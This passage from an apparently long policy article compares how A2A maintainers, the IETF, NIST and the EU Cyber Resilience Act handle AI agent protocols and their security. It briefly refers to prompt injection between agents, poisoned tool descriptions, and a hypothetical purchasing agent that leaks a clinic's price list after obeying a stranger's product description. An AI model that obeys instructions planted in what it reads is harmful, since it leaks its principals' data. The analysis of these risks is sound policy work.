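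That disagreement matters because a workload usually does what its code specifies, while an agent decides what to do next from text it has just read. At the July meeting, Kathleen Moriarty said people had found that OAuth did not fit agents and pointed to alternative proposals, including one involving Pieter Kasselman himself. Naveed Ihsanullah said that because credentials expire, a record of them may not show years later who was responsible for an agent.

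The draft's intended status is "Informational", so it would not be a standard even if the IETF published it in that form. Its June revision was due to expire on 3 December 2026.

### Speed and control of the code

The case for a foundation led by implementers rests on what A2A achieved in its first year. The protocol went from release to version 1.0 in eleven months. In August 2025, IBM merged its Agent Communication Protocol into A2A, so developers had one fewer protocol to choose from. Ghumare reports that more than 150 organisations now support A2A.

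The maintainers also control the official software development kits, so they can turn a rule into working code. Servers built for version 0.3 accepted an agent mixing a direct answer with updates on a task. In version 1.0, the server reports an error, so the developer finds the mistake when testing. Thomson and Schinazi recommended this strictness for Internet protocols in general, but the IETF can't build it into other people's software.

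However, Ghumare says almost everything in the 2025 guides to A2A, including his or her own, is now wrong in its details. Even the location of the agent card changed. The maintainers eased the transition by letting one server support both versions and by treating a request that doesn't state a version as 0.3. Old programs keep working as long as servers offer the old version, so A2A's next security change may be slow to reach them, as happened with SSL 3.0.

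### Wider review

The IETF argued in its January post on agents that drawing on many people's views gives standards wider reach than one vendor could achieve. This is less persuasive now that A2A and MCP both belong to a foundation that includes competing companies. A better argument is that an IETF group must address technical objections from anyone, whereas publicly supporting A2A doesn't give an organisation a vote on the protocol.

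An objection during the IETF's ballot on *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) improved DAWN's charter. An earlier version limited the work to discovery "within a local network, within an organization, or between organizations", which excludes almost nothing. Roman Danyliw, a member of the IETF's technical leadership, blocked the charter on 31 August and asked what limit those words set. The approved version gives an example of each setting and restricts the third to cooperating parties that already trust one another. Getting from the July meeting to an approved charter took three months, and the group had not yet designed anything.

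At the agentproto meeting, 137 people told the chairs they would write or review documents, but only 42 said they would implement the protocols, which is a weakness in the IETF's case. Another 28 said they would not implement them, and 40 had no opinion. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the A2A and MCP communities, whose protocols already handled sessions at scale, would rebuild them on a new IETF layer. Parisa Foroughi pointed out that A2A already has an identifier that agents can share when they work towards the same goal.

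Brian Trammell suggested that the IETF define what such an identifier means, so that A2A and other protocols could adopt the definition. Farrell wanted the group to wait until others had produced a working example and then decide which gaps to fill. Either approach would use the IETF's careful review without asking developers to abandon working code. Someone from the MCP project had proposed a change to the charter, which suggested some interest from the developers' side.

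Cullen Jennings argued for doing the work at the IETF because it is rigorous about security and privacy, and some uses of agents can't yet be made reasonably secure. That rigour comes mostly from experience with networks. According to Liu's minutes, one current gap is that network experts are generally "not able to perform threat modelling", at least for agents. The IETF can therefore examine a login protocol well and still overlook what happens when a model reads the message.

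Both kinds of body have so far mostly left that problem to others. A2A treats an agent's internal workings as outside the protocol's scope, and DAWN excludes judgements about trust. The proposed agentproto charter excluded the security of an agent's behaviour, although Altanai Bisht objected that the protocol could at least carry signals to help applications detect misuse. Rosenberg and Jennings give prompt injection between agents less than a page of their 26-page draft. None of this work would stop the seller's request for prices.

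### Government guidance and European law

Governments have mostly given advice. The NSA's assessment of MCP and the NCSC's warning about prompt injection describe risks for organisations, but neither binds the developers of agents or protocols. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance that is usually voluntary for companies. In February 2026, it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards and open protocols for agents. That month, NIST's cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on a project to apply existing identity standards to agents, much as Kasselman and colleagues propose.

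NIST's support can still influence what companies build, because government agencies and large firms often base their purchasing requirements on its guidance. A company that wants to sell them agents may then have to follow security rules that a protocol makes optional.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, goes further by creating legal duties. It covers "products with digital elements", which include most software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. It has no special category for AI agents, but a purchasing agent that the clinic installs on its own computers would normally be covered. An agent that runs only as an online service generally would not be, unless it is part of a product that needs the service to work.

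From 11 September 2026, the Act requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the flaw, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The main requirements, including secure design and handling vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, apply from 11 December 2027.

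It is uncertain whether the leak of the clinic's price list would trigger a report. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and an agent that obeys a stranger's product description seems to fit. The manufacturer could answer that the agent worked as designed and that every language model has this weakness. Several companies gave similar answers when Shaikh and Montaruli reported poisoned tool descriptions. Under the Act, the company no longer makes the final decision, because national authorities can investigate a product and order corrections.

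The Act can apply to the organisation that supports the code, though it doesn't regulate the specification itself, because a document isn't a product. A body that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use may count as an "open-source software steward". The Linux Foundation could be one for the official A2A and MCP kits. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy that covers how it handles vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with the authorities, but it can't be fined. A2A's .NET kit would be an obvious place to start, because its security page gave no address for reporting a flaw.

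The Act also presumes that a product meets its requirements if the manufacturer follows the relevant harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from the European standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Following an A2A specification or an IETF RFC doesn't create this presumption by itself. One of the European organisations would first have to build the document's content into a harmonised standard, and the Commission would have to list that standard in the EU's Official Journal.
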